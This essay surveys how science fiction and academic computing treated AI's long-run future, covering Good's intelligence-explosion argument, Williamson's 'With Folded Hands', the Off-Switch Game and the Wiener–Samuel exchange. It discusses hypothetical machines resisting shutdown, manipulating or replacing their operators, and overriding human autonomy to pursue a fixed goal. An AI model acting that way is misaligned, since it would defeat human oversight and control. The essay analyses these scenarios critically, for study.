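# How academic computer science and science fiction have dealt with the long-run future of AI

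## What is being compared, and what would count as engagement?

In 1965 the British statistician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in *Advances in Computers*, a series of survey volumes for computing researchers. Good had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War and held a post at the Atlas Computer Laboratory. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one more intelligent than people, argued that the first one would set off an "intelligence explosion", and remarked: "It is curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction."

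People have made versions of that remark ever since. Science fiction has plenty of machines that outthink, govern or replace their makers. University computer science departments train many of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI), but by most accounts they have published far less about where the work might lead over decades.

Some versions of the complaint go too far. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper's *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* describes machines that threaten humanity's survival as "once the exclusive domain of science fiction", directly after quoting Good's argument, which appeared in a computing series. Turing had given a similar warning in 1951, as the AI researcher Yorick Wilks recalled in his lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). Good himself wrote that the point was made "seldom", a claim about frequency that can be checked. His own evidence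 for it was thin. He cited three earlier works that made the point, all of them his own: a book review of 1951, an IBM research report of 1959 and an essay of 1962. Either few others had made it or he had not searched thoroughly.

### Good's argument, one step at a time

The argument takes up one paragraph of a paper more than fifty pages long, most of which is about how brains store and recall meanings. The philosopher David Chalmers later broke the argument into numbered premises in *The Singularity* (2010), whose title is the popular name for the same event. His version makes it easier to see what each step assumes.

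Good's argument requires that someone first build an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it more likely than not that one would exist before 2000. B. V. Bowden had told British television viewers in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, because there was already an easier way of making human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, doubling the cost would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. He gave no derivation for this claim, which assumes that nothing special happens at the human level, so that more money or better methods keep increasing a machine's ability.

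In his 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he had pictured machines progressing from the intelligence of a small lizard to that of a human baby, at many times the expense, and then to that of a baby Newton for a little more. He admitted that machines might hit a ceiling, but bet that they wouldn't. Chalmers gives a better reason for that bet, which is that people can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm once they have it. But he notes that if the first human-level machine is a copied brain, copying it more accurately will not make it more intelligent.

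The next step, that this machine can design better machines than people can, follows from the definition because designing machines is an intellectual activity. But including that ability makes the definition harder to satisfy. If intelligence is a loose bundle of skills, engineers might build something brilliant at most of them and mediocre at designing computers. It would not count as ultraintelligent, and no explosion would follow from it. Chalmers addresses this by dropping the word "intelligence". The argument then needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as skill at programming, and some link between that ability and the others that people care about.

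A machine that can design better machines than people can might still be unable to design one better than itself. Good does not address this gap. Chalmers argues that because people designed the first machine, it is no better than the best machine they can design. Since it is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than their best, and therefore better than itself.

The process then has to repeat, and Chalmers puts the most weight on this step. Each gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system, an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% more capable than its parent, the machine after 49 generations is more than a hundred times as capable as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, which is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, capability levels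 off about 21% above the starting point. Machines design better machines in both cases, but only the first leads to an explosion, and Good's paragraph gives no way to tell which to expect.

"Explosion" also implies speed. Good used "explosive" to mean a development far faster than any science had seen before. Repetition alone does not guarantee that speed, because 49 generations at thirty years each would take nearly 1,500 years. Chalmers has to add the premise that the successors will run on hardware much faster than human brains.

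An intelligence explosion also requires people or machines that want to continue it. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it does not want to lose its job. He answers that the machine could gradually improve itself instead, but this does not address a machine that has no interest in the project, or governments that forbid it. Chalmers thinks that if the explosion does not happen, the most likely reason is a failure of motivation.

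Good concluded that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before that proviso. The proviso matters because the plan is to learn how to control the machine by asking it, which works only if it is already under enough control to answer honestly. In the IBM report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good had written that the outcome could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, but he did not explain how to do this.

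People still argue about the same steps in Good's argument. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the worry about diminishing returns precise with a formal model of AI systems doing AI research. It separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of research that a given stock of computers yields on those tasks. If only the yield improves, progress eventually stalls, because the tasks that still need people hold up everything else. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) restate Good's loop as a problem for governments. According to the summary from GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI policy, they think the loop could overcome such frictions. Unlike Good, they also have data. Anthropic, an AI company, reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of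 its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months before.

### The terms

Academic computer science means teaching and research in university computing departments, along with the conferences, journals, societies and funders that judge it. It excludes company laboratories and philosophers, even those who write a lot about computers. This definition affects what is counted. Of the four academics Chalmers lists as having discussed the singularity before him, Nick Bostrom is a philosopher and Robin Hanson an economist. *Machine Smart*, a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, credits science fiction authors with having explored the subject at length and says it is now the philosophers' turn. Neither the novels nor Bostrom's book would count as academic computer science.

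A long-run trajectory is a path AI might take over decades, including the possible arrival of machines that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, and the effects on society. It excludes near-term questions, such as how good translation software will be next year.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. Definitions vary, which accounts for much of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive. Superintelligence, the current word for what Good called ultraintelligence, means a machine far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. As a yardstick, Chalmers suggests that it should be as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

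An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Writers now often apply the term to superintelligence, whereas Good claimed in his first sentence that human survival depended on building such a machine early. AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems reliable, controllable and consistent with what people intend. It covers the part of the problem for which Good relied on the machine being docile.

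An AI winter is a period when funding and interest fall after researchers fail to keep their promises. Chalmers describes a pattern in which the pioneers of a method predict great things and disappointment follows. Good, for example, guessed in 1962 that his machines would arrive in 1978. By 1965 he said only that they would probably arrive before the century ended.

### What counts as engagement

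A field can engage with these matters in several ways, and may be strong in one and absent from another. Forecasting means predicting what will happen and when. Analysis of consequences means assuming some development and working out what would follow. Good also did this in his 1962 essay, where he predicted that there would be overpopulation once machines had eliminated disease, and that robots would cause unemployment once they were efficient. He proposed that there should eventually be a single machine under the control of the United Nations. In his 1965 paper, he took an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world and valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative.

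Technical research differs from the other forms of engagement because it tries to change the outcome. An example would be a proof that a certain design will accept correction from its operators. Good did no such research on control, and he warned his readers that he had no blueprint to offer. Teaching counts when the subject appears in a course or a textbook, where students meet it as part of the discipline. Official statements come from bodies that speak for the field, such as a learned society or a panel that it appoints. Unlike one professor's forecast, a course or a society's report shows that an institution was interested in the subject.

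Private beliefs do not count as engagement. If every professor in a department expects AGI within thirty years but none of them writes or teaches about it, the department has not engaged, because nobody outside can check their reasoning and no student or official can use it. Shahar Avin makes a related point in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), that surveys of experts show what people think but not why. A survey showing widespread concern is therefore evidence about opinion, and if the respondents publish nothing, their concern only makes their silence more puzzling. A careful paper arguing that no intelligence explosion will ever happen is full engagement, so a critic who counts only worried papers will undercount the engagement.

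Popular books by academics are hard to classify. A professor who sets out an argument about superintelligence for general readers has published an analysis, and it would be odd to ignore it. But such books have usually not been through the field's peer review, and including them will make the gap look smaller than it would if we counted only conference papers.

Computer scientists publish new work mainly at annual conferences. Several other researchers review each paper, usually anonymously, asking what is new and whether the evidence supports it, and conferences reject most submissions. Grants pay for doctoral students and equipment, and researchers win them by persuading a panel of specialists that a project is feasible within a few years. In the American system, a junior professor has roughly six years to earn tenure, a permanent post, and the department decides largely on publications,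 grants and letters from senior people elsewhere. Because other specialists judge the work at every stage, researchers have a reason to choose questions that specialists know how to assess. Good's 1962 essay was published differently, in *The Scientist Speculates*, a volume whose subtitle described its contents as partly-baked ideas.

### Three claims that people run together

Chalmers also shows how discussions of the gap tend to combine separate claims. Within a few lines he writes that academics have mostly not taken an interest in the singularity, that its speculative flavour may be the reason, and that their resistance is "a shame". He may be right about all three, but each needs its own evidence.

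We can test whether the gap exists by counting the papers, courses and official reports that dealt with the long run, though we have to decide what total to compare them with. It is harder to show what caused the gap. If the proposed cause is that tenure committees dislike speculation, we need evidence that this affected what researchers wrote, such as tenured researchers writing more about the long run than untenured ones. If the proposed cause is a lack of funding, it would help to show that the subject grew once money for it appeared. To blame the field, we would also have to show that computer scientists could have done something useful at the time, that they had reason to realise it, and that the work they neglected would have been worth more than the work they did instead.

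One can therefore accept that there is a gap without blaming the field for it, since perhaps nobody in 1975 could have said anything about superintelligence that would be useful today. One can also blame a field that wrote a lot about the subject but did so carelessly. Critics tend to infer timidity from silence, and then guilt from timidity. Defenders tend to start with good reasons for leaving the subject alone and end up denying that anyone left it alone.

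### An uneven comparison

The two sides also face quite different tests, since a story has to be imaginable while a paper has to be defensible at every step. Fredric Brown's short story "Answer", published in 1954, opens with a ceremony in which someone solders the last connection between all the giant computers in the universe. *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, in *Scientific American*, points out that the whole story fits on one double-spaced typewritten page. Readers don't expect Brown to explain how the wiring works. Chalmers's philosophical treatment of the singularity takes 59 journal pages, and he disclaims any knockdown arguments.

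So it is no surprise that fiction arrived early and covered a lot of ground, and its head start does not by itself count against anybody. But the freedom also has drawbacks, and Avin lists several reasons why fiction can mislead as a guide to AI. Authors have to entertain. They, and especially film-makers, prefer an AI with a body, so robots crowd out software and networks. Hardly anyone holds them to account for a bad forecast, since audiences and critics judge the work on other grounds. People also remember the few stories that now look prescient and forget the rest, which makes the genre seem more accurate than it was. Academics have reputations at stake, and Avin finds that this generally makes their arguments better, but that their predictions still tend to fare poorly, as Good's dates did.

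Fiction is a fair standard for judging which questions academic computer scientists could have raised, but a poor one for judging how much of an answer they should have produced. If a magazine writer could raise a question in 1954, a professor could have raised it too, even without a method for answering it.

The two groups also overlap more than the comparison suggests. Jackson Granholm drew on his experience with a big machine at Boeing to write a story in which the operators ask a supercomputer to design its own superior successor. He published it in a journal that computing professionals read for technical news (JF Ptak Science Books, 2011). By 2026 some of the roles had swapped. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all university computer scientists, co-wrote the September paper on the intelligence explosion. In the same month Ramez Naam, who wrote a trilogy of science fiction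 novels, made the sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

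## What did science fiction work out before computer scientists did?

Science fiction writers reached several of the main ideas about advanced AI decades before anyone published a technical treatment of them. Mathematicians reached others at about the same time as the writers, or earlier. For each of eight ideas, we can compare a well-known early story with the earliest serious treatment by a mathematician, engineer or computer scientist, or in one of the field's own publications. The early technical entries come from mathematicians because universities had hardly any computing departments before the 1960s. Earlier stories and technical treatments may well exist.

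### Eight ideas and their dates

The English writer Samuel Butler argued in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, "Darwin among the Machines", that machines were evolving much as animals do, with people doing the breeding. He expected people to end up as the machines' domestic animals. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a society has destroyed its machines for this reason. Butler had no account of how a machine could reproduce, but John von Neumann gave one in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture published in 1951. A machine that carries a description of itself can build a copy, and changing the description produces a different machine, possibly a more complicated one.

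In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a company sells artificial workers until there is nothing left for people to do. *Encounters with Emergent Deities* (Hipple, 2020) quotes the lines that explain why production continues even though the universities petition for limits. The shareholders refuse, and governments want more robots for their armies. The robots then revolt and leave one person alive. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, took up the economic problem in *Cybernetics* (1948), warning that automatic machines would devalue ordinary mental work as earlier machines had devalued physical work.

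John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) has machines that design their own successors. Good made the same point in his 1959 IBM report.

Isaac Asimov's "Runaround" (1942) is about a robot whose rules conflict. Asimov's robots follow Three Laws, in order of priority: do not harm people or let them come to harm, obey orders, and protect yourself. On Mercury, a robot receives a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous to it. Its makers had strengthened the third law because the robot was expensive. The danger outweighs the order near the pool but not further away, so the robot circles at the distance where the two balance. A man breaks the deadlock by risking his own life, which triggers the First Law. The laws are written as a strict ranking but behave in the story as weights, and this is a sharper observation about rule-following machines than the laws themselves.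 In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (*Computer*, 1993), Roger Clarke analysed what the laws would mean for real systems.

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines manage the world economy and quietly sideline the people who oppose them, because removing the machines would harm humanity. That same year, Wiener discussed a proposed "machine to govern" in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He credited the idea to a Dominican friar who had reviewed his earlier book in 1948.

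D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) describes an American defence computer that nobody can switch off. In the film version, as Hipple recounts it, the computer finds its Soviet counterpart, merges with it and detonates warheads in their silos to enforce a world peace on its own terms. Wiener had already warned, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), that a machine trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing national survival. He also warned more generally about badly chosen goals, which makes the article the technical counterpart of Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), a story about robots that protect people too well.

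Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) follows people who raise software creatures for years and have to decide what they owe the creatures when the company behind the platform closes. Michael LaChat's "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics" (*AI Magazine*, 1986) had already discussed whether an artificial person would have moral rights.

| Idea | Early fiction | Technical treatment | Interval |
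|---|---|---|---|
| Machines evolve | Butler, 1863 (letter) and 1872 (novel) | von Neumann, 1951 | Fiction first by 88 or 79 years |
| Machines replace workers | Čapek, 1920 | Wiener, 1948 | Fiction first by 28 years |
| Machines design better machines | Campbell, 1932 | Good, 1959 | Fiction first by 27 years |
| Rules conflict | Asimov, 1942 | Clarke, 1993 | Fiction first by 51 years |
| Obedient protection does harm | Williamson, 1947 | Wiener, 1960 | Fiction first by 13 years |
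| Machines manage the economy | Asimov, 1950 | Wiener, 1950 | Same year |
| A defence computer escapes control | Jones, 1966 | Wiener, 1960 | Technical work first by 6 years |
| Software minds have moral claims | Chiang, 2010 | LaChat, 1986 | Technical publication first by 24 years |

Fiction leads in five of the eight rows, but averaging the intervals would mean little because they depend heavily on which story represents each idea. If we replace *Colossus* with Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), in which automated weapons redesign themselves and turn on both sides, fiction leads that row by seven years. *R.U.R.* has a campaigner who wants to free the robots, so on a looser reading of the last row, fiction leads by 66 years. The list also favours fiction because it starts from ideas that famous stories are known for. Starting from technical papers and looking for matching stories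 would produce a table less favourable to fiction.

Half of the technical entries are Wiener's. Without them, the technical side would seem to have reached these ideas a good deal later, and one mathematician writing for general readers is weak evidence that researchers in the field were paying attention.

### How "With Folded Hands" specifies a goal badly

Williamson's story appeared in July 1947 in *Astounding Science Fiction*, then the leading American magazine of the genre. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, finds that a rival has opened a shop there overnight. The rival's machines, called humanoids, are small, graceful and competent. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm."

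The humanoids begin with a free trial in every home. One asks Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for its service, and calls the document a legal formality. One of his salesmen resigns cheerfully, because his own humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. The bank calls in Underhill's loans. He drives home upset and runs a stop light. A humanoid officer catches up with him and explains that driving is much too dangerous for humans and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. When he protests that he would rather run his business and look after himself, he learns that the Prime Directive makes this impossible.

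The trouble comes from what the directive leaves out, since the humanoids never malfunction or disobey it. Suppose a machine always picks the option with the lowest expected harm. A man driving to work has, say, a one-in-ten-million chance of being killed, and the machine would halve that risk by driving for him. It takes the wheel even though he enjoys driving, because its goal gives his enjoyment no weight. For the same reason, it would take the wheel even if the reduction in risk were a thousand times smaller.

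The directive also requires obedience but doesn't rank it against protection, and in practice protection takes priority. Asimov's explicit ranking would not have helped. His First Law forbids a robot to let a person come to harm "through inaction" and overrides any order, so it would still let a humanoid take away someone's car keys. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* notes that both writers' robots are based on the same basic rules.

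Williamson then rules out the obvious remedy of changing the directive. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids. He wanted machines that nobody, himself included, could turn to war, so he put their central brain beyond human interference. He has spent decades trying to undo this, but he fails. The humanoids operate on the brains of people who resist and, according to Troynovant, remove even the memory of having rebelled. By the directive's own measure the operation is a success, because the patient is safe and says he is happy.

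In 1991 remarks reproduced by Galaxy Press, Williamson traced the story to the atomic bomb and the general feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might prove disastrous in the long run. Computers had little to do with its origin. He told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that he always began with an abstract idea and built the characters around it, which may be why this story is so easy to restate as an argument.

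### What the technical version adds

Wiener made the general point in a 1960 article, where he wrote that if we cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was more exact in a 2014 comment for the website Edge. He wrote that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. In Williamson's story the neglected variable is people's freedom to run their own lives, which falls to zero.

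Russell's version applies equally to a program that schedules deliveries, because it doesn't depend on robots, a directive in English or a theme of protection. An engineer can use it to look for trouble among the things that the objective leaves out, whereas a reader of Williamson could conclude that the danger lies in kindness, or in the word "harm". Unlike the story, Russell's version says only that the problem happens "often". If the neglected variables barely affect the objective, changing them does little to improve the result, so the system may leave them alone.

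Researchers can also ask what would make a machine accept correction. In 1951, in a passage that Wilks quotes, Turing mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments. At the end of Fredric Brown's "Answer", published three years later, a universal computer declares itself God, and when a man leaps for the switch, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. Brown raised a good objection to Turing's remedy in a single line, but he didn't explain when a machine would resist.

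*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, shows in a simple case why a machine might let a person switch it off. The machine is considering an action and does not know how much the person would value it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person veto it. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Proposing is worth 7, because the person blocks the action whenever it would be bad. A machine that is unsure what people want therefore gains by letting them control the switch. If it is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by proposing it first.

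This result assumes that the person knows what is good for them. The more often people veto good actions by mistake, the less the machine gains by asking. Williamson's humanoids are certain of their goal, and they treat a man's objections as part of his unhappiness. The story combines these two faults, but the model separates them, and they need different repairs. However, the model is tiny and is not a design for a safe machine.

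Wilks doubts that any of this applies to a machine worth calling superintelligent. He finds Bostrom's example of a machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips no more plausible than the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. He asks why something so clever would keep a fixed goal, when people change theirs as circumstances change and a living species that could not adapt would die out. That is a fair question about machines that choose their own goals, but Sledge deliberately fixed the humanoids' goal, for what seemed good safety reasons. A machine can also fully understand that a man is miserable without having any goal that gives it a reason to prevent his misery.

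### What the plots get wrong

Fiction writers usually assumed away half of the problem. Asimov's laws and Williamson's directive are English sentences built into robots that already understand them. Nobody knows how to build the concept of "harm" into a machine that way. Wilks, though sceptical about superintelligence, remarks that Asimov was trying to answer Bostrom's central question of how to get human values into a machine. The stories show what happens when the chosen words are wrong, but offer little on the case where the words are fine and the machine has learned something else from its training.

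Avin's remarks on embodiment suggest that writers make robots humanlike partly because it makes stories easier to tell. Williamson avoids this to some extent. His humanoids explain that they are only the senses and limbs of one great brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, so the intelligence in the story is closer to a network than to a person. But the characters still need someone to talk to, so Underhill meets this intelligence as a small black figure that opens the kitchen door and reaches for his hat.

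A plot also needs a small cast. The humanoids have taken over whole planets, but the story follows one bankrupt salesman and his lodger. Lone inventors such as Sledge, or Forbin in *Colossus*, make the loss of control one man's mistake, whereas large technical projects involve thousands of people, with budgets, rivals and committees. Čapek, who includes shareholders and armies, is the best exception among these works. Authors also struggle to write characters much cleverer than themselves. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, found stories set after the arrival of superhuman machines hard to write for much the same reason.

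Fiction favors villains and winnable contests because suspense depends on an opponent that wants something and heroes who have a chance. Hipple describes how *Star Trek*, a weekly series that had to bring its captain back for the next episode, repeatedly sent him against tyrannical computers, which he usually defeated by talking to them until they destroyed themselves. Bostrom made a complementary point in 2002 by asking when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such a film would not be very entertaining, regardless of how likely the event was.

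People often lose in the works discussed here, as they do in *R.U.R.*, "With Folded Hands" and *Colossus*. But even these bleak stories include a struggle slow enough to follow, and somebody is left at the end who understands what happened. A disaster that nobody noticed until it was over would make a poor story, and so would twenty years of uneventful improvement.

Commercial pressure did not always favour gloom. Hugo Gernsback, who founded the first science fiction magazine in 1926, wanted the genre to promote technology, and in 1931 he scolded writers "who should know better" for treating machines as a Frankenstein's monster. Avin adds that the most popular works get most of the attention, so visions of the future from marginalised groups get less, even when published. The public therefore remembers science fiction's view of AI from a small sample of what writers imagined, chosen mostly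 for its appeal.

### Are stories evidence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, objects to people reasoning about it from stories as if the events in them had happened. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that more than half the time people answered him by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for writing fiction.

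His objection is that stories are specific as well as untrue. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and admit ignorance, but a novelist has to choose, and every choice makes the whole story less likely. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the whole plot has about an 11% chance of being right, though it will feel more convincing than a vague outline would.

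He also argues that a story makes people skip most of the work of inquiry. He calls the scenario of *The Matrix* a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so picking out one among 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits. After 98 bits only four candidates remain, and ordinary debate could settle which is right. People who start by asking "will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" act as if somebody had already gathered those 98 bits, when a scriptwriter chose the candidate for other reasons. The question also frames the future as a war of us against them, which draws attention away from matters such as how many different kinds of mind an AI could have.

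Yudkowsky argues that viewers treat the film as a historical case even though they don't believe it. He once caught himself doing the same with a novel. Someone cited one of Vinge's characters as evidence that brain implants would not help intelligence much, and Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, before realising that he was arguing about a fictional person as if he were real. He would give some weight to Vinge's decision to write the character that way, since it may reflect what Vinge expected, but he would not treat what happens to the character as evidence.

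By this standard, the humanoids' takeover is not evidence that protective machines will become tyrants. Williamson chose this outcome, and he could have written a happy ending with the same directive. His choice may indicate what he feared, but the story's vividness is no reason to raise an estimate of the danger.

An inquiry needs evidence, but someone also has to think of the possibilities to investigate. Hipple recommends science fiction to researchers as an existing collection of thought experiments. Philosophers invent cases too, and no one rejects a thought experiment because it never happened. The comparison is imperfect because stories add detail that a good thought experiment leaves out, but a reader can remove that detail afterwards. Without it, Williamson's story makes a conditional claim: if a powerful machine gives no weight to something people value, it will sacrifice that thing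 for small gains elsewhere. Anyone can test this claim with pencil and paper, even though Underhill is fictional.

Some people credit science fiction with foresight. The economist Robert Fogel recalled, in a passage Econlib quotes, that his teacher Simon Kuznets thought nineteenth-century science fiction writers had come closer to predicting the future than economists, who kept announcing that progress could not continue. But nobody in the anecdote counted the writers who were wrong, and it concerns economic growth in general, not AI.

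Yudkowsky himself accepts that an idea's origin in fiction should not count against it either. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, says that science fiction writers are neither prophets nor "anti-prophets" and gives the example of H. G. Wells, who described an atomic bomb in a 1914 novel. Wells got the details wrong, as his bomb burned for days instead of exploding all at once. But President Roosevelt would have made a serious mistake if he had known the novel and dismissed Einstein's 1939 warning as science fiction.

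The reply to Yudkowsky's remaining point, about where hypotheses come from, is weaker. Stories offer possibilities that entertain, so someone who takes hypotheses only from fiction will examine many robot uprisings and few undramatic software failures. The remedy is to draw hypotheses from other sources as well.

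## Who in computing wrote about the long run before 2008, and how were they received?

The usual account, in which computer scientists ignored the long run until outsiders raised it, often skips most of the period in which AI became an academic field. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of research on the risks of language models, gives a typical version: most early researchers worked on algorithms and particular tasks, while "pioneers like Norbert Wiener and Eliezer Yudkowsky" warned of dangers and got little attention. Wiener died in 1964, fifteen years before Yudkowsky was born. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, has a similar gap. Its history runs from Butler and Čapek through Turing, Wiener and Good, then jumps to 2001.

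People in computing did write about the subject in those years, and some of them got detailed answers.

### Turing's two broadcasts

Turing gave his warning twice on BBC radio, around 1951. *Can Digital Computers Think?* aired on 15 May 1951 as the second lecture in a series that also featured Max Newman and Maurice Wilkes. He gave the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on The '51 Society, a programme from Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's talk each week.

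Turing began the second talk by questioning the common claim that you cannot make a machine think for you. He sketched how a machine might learn from a teacher, then used a few sentences at the end to consider what would follow if this worked. He thought intellectuals would resist for fear of losing their jobs, but would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines, and would not keep up for long. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits on one another. He said people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

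Most of Turing's colleagues rejected the idea that machines could think, so they had no reason to ask what thinking machines would do next. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* he guessed that most scientists regarded talk of mechanical brains as a newspaper stunt, and he mentioned that Douglas Hartree, who had already spoken in the series, took a different view. Good recalled in 1962 that when Turing wrote his article on thinking machines, most scientists had relied on a kind of "biological induction", presumably the inference that only living things could think because only living things ever had. It also didn't help that Turing gave his warning on the radio, and that the second talk was printed only after his death.

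### Wiener's argument and Samuel's refutation

Wiener received a proper reply from the person best placed to give one. He lectured to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* printed the lecture in May 1960. His warnings were already newsworthy. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping headed "Machines That Think Held Evil".

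Besides its remarks on war games and badly chosen purposes, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) makes an argument about time. Wiener started by rejecting the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. His evidence was a checkers program from IBM. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the value of the pieces and their mobility. A learning program also stops between games, reviews the record and looks for weights that fit the won games better. After ten to twenty hours of this, the checkers program could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener admitted that the list of factors stayed fixed. But the programmer no longer chose the weights, so he could not foresee how the machine would play.

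Wiener concluded that people might work out why a machine did what it did only after it had finished, when it was too late to intervene. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are, even though his muscles work. The owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output may go bankrupt from unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, even though the factory followed his instructions.

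Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* in September 1960, under Wiener's own title with "A Refutation" added. In the extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel reasserts the claim Wiener had attacked, that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, unless it malfunctions. He argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer has specified. To believe otherwise, Samuel wrote, was to believe either in magic or that man's will was an illusion.

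The saying is true, but it doesn't answer Wiener, who was worried about what people can foresee in time. A program and its inputs determine the output, but a programmer may be unable to tell what the output will be without running the program. Nobody knows the result of a perfectly played game of chess, for example, even though the rules determine it.

Samuel also seems not to have noticed how much he conceded with the phrase about subsidiary intentions. If the bottle factory could place its own orders, it might derive from the goal of maximum output the aim of buying all the glass in the county, which its owner never intended. Samuel could answer that the owner is to blame for stating his goal badly, but Wiener would have agreed, since he had been complaining about badly stated goals.

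Samuel's objection is stronger against another part of Wiener's article. Wiener wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, and pointed to clever Greek slaves who must have dominated their Roman masters. But an intelligent slave is hard to control because he already has wishes of his own, and Wiener never explained where a machine would get such wishes. Samuel's objection stands here, although the bottle factory can ruin its owner without having a will.

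Wiener had once held a view close to Samuel's. In 1952 he wrote that machines were dangerous only as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981) quoted that line with approval in drafts of a commentary for P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works. In the drafts, Samuel described the later Wiener as having an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and called his fears largely unjustified. Wiener had been confident in 1952 because computers were greatly inferior to brains in size and complexity. Samuel conceded that this gap had narrowed a good deal by 1981, but he declared Wiener's 1952 conclusion still valid without offering a new reason for it.

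Wiener kept writing and speaking about the danger until his death. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report, he said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, and blamed intellectual laziness. He also gave lectures on the theme and wrote a short book about it, *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). In *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, Hong (2004) reports that the book was popular and widely reviewed, and treats the *Science* article as the start of a new way of thinking about people and machines. But the people who argue about machines in Hong's history are mostly social critics such as Lewis Mumford, Jacques Ellul and Herbert Marcuse, who criticized technological society in general. So Wiener's large audience was unlikely to work on his technical problem.

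His article gives a reason why scientists might not write about the long run. He wrote that fifty years in the development of science are like a day in an individual's life, so each scientist can see only a small part of where the work is going. He thought they had a duty to try anyway.

### A proposed association and a poll

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, quotes Good's 1970 explanation of why Turing's remedy of turning off the power might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, advise that they be well paid, select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Good wanted somebody to start an association to study such matters, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The American learned society for AI did not convene a panel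 on the long run until 2008.

Like Good, Donald Michie thought the question worth asking. Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field in 1972 and published the results in *Nature* the next year. Oscar Firschein and three colleagues presented his figures more readably in *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, a paper at the 1973 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The paper also included their own forecast of when specialists expected particular applications and what effects these would have.

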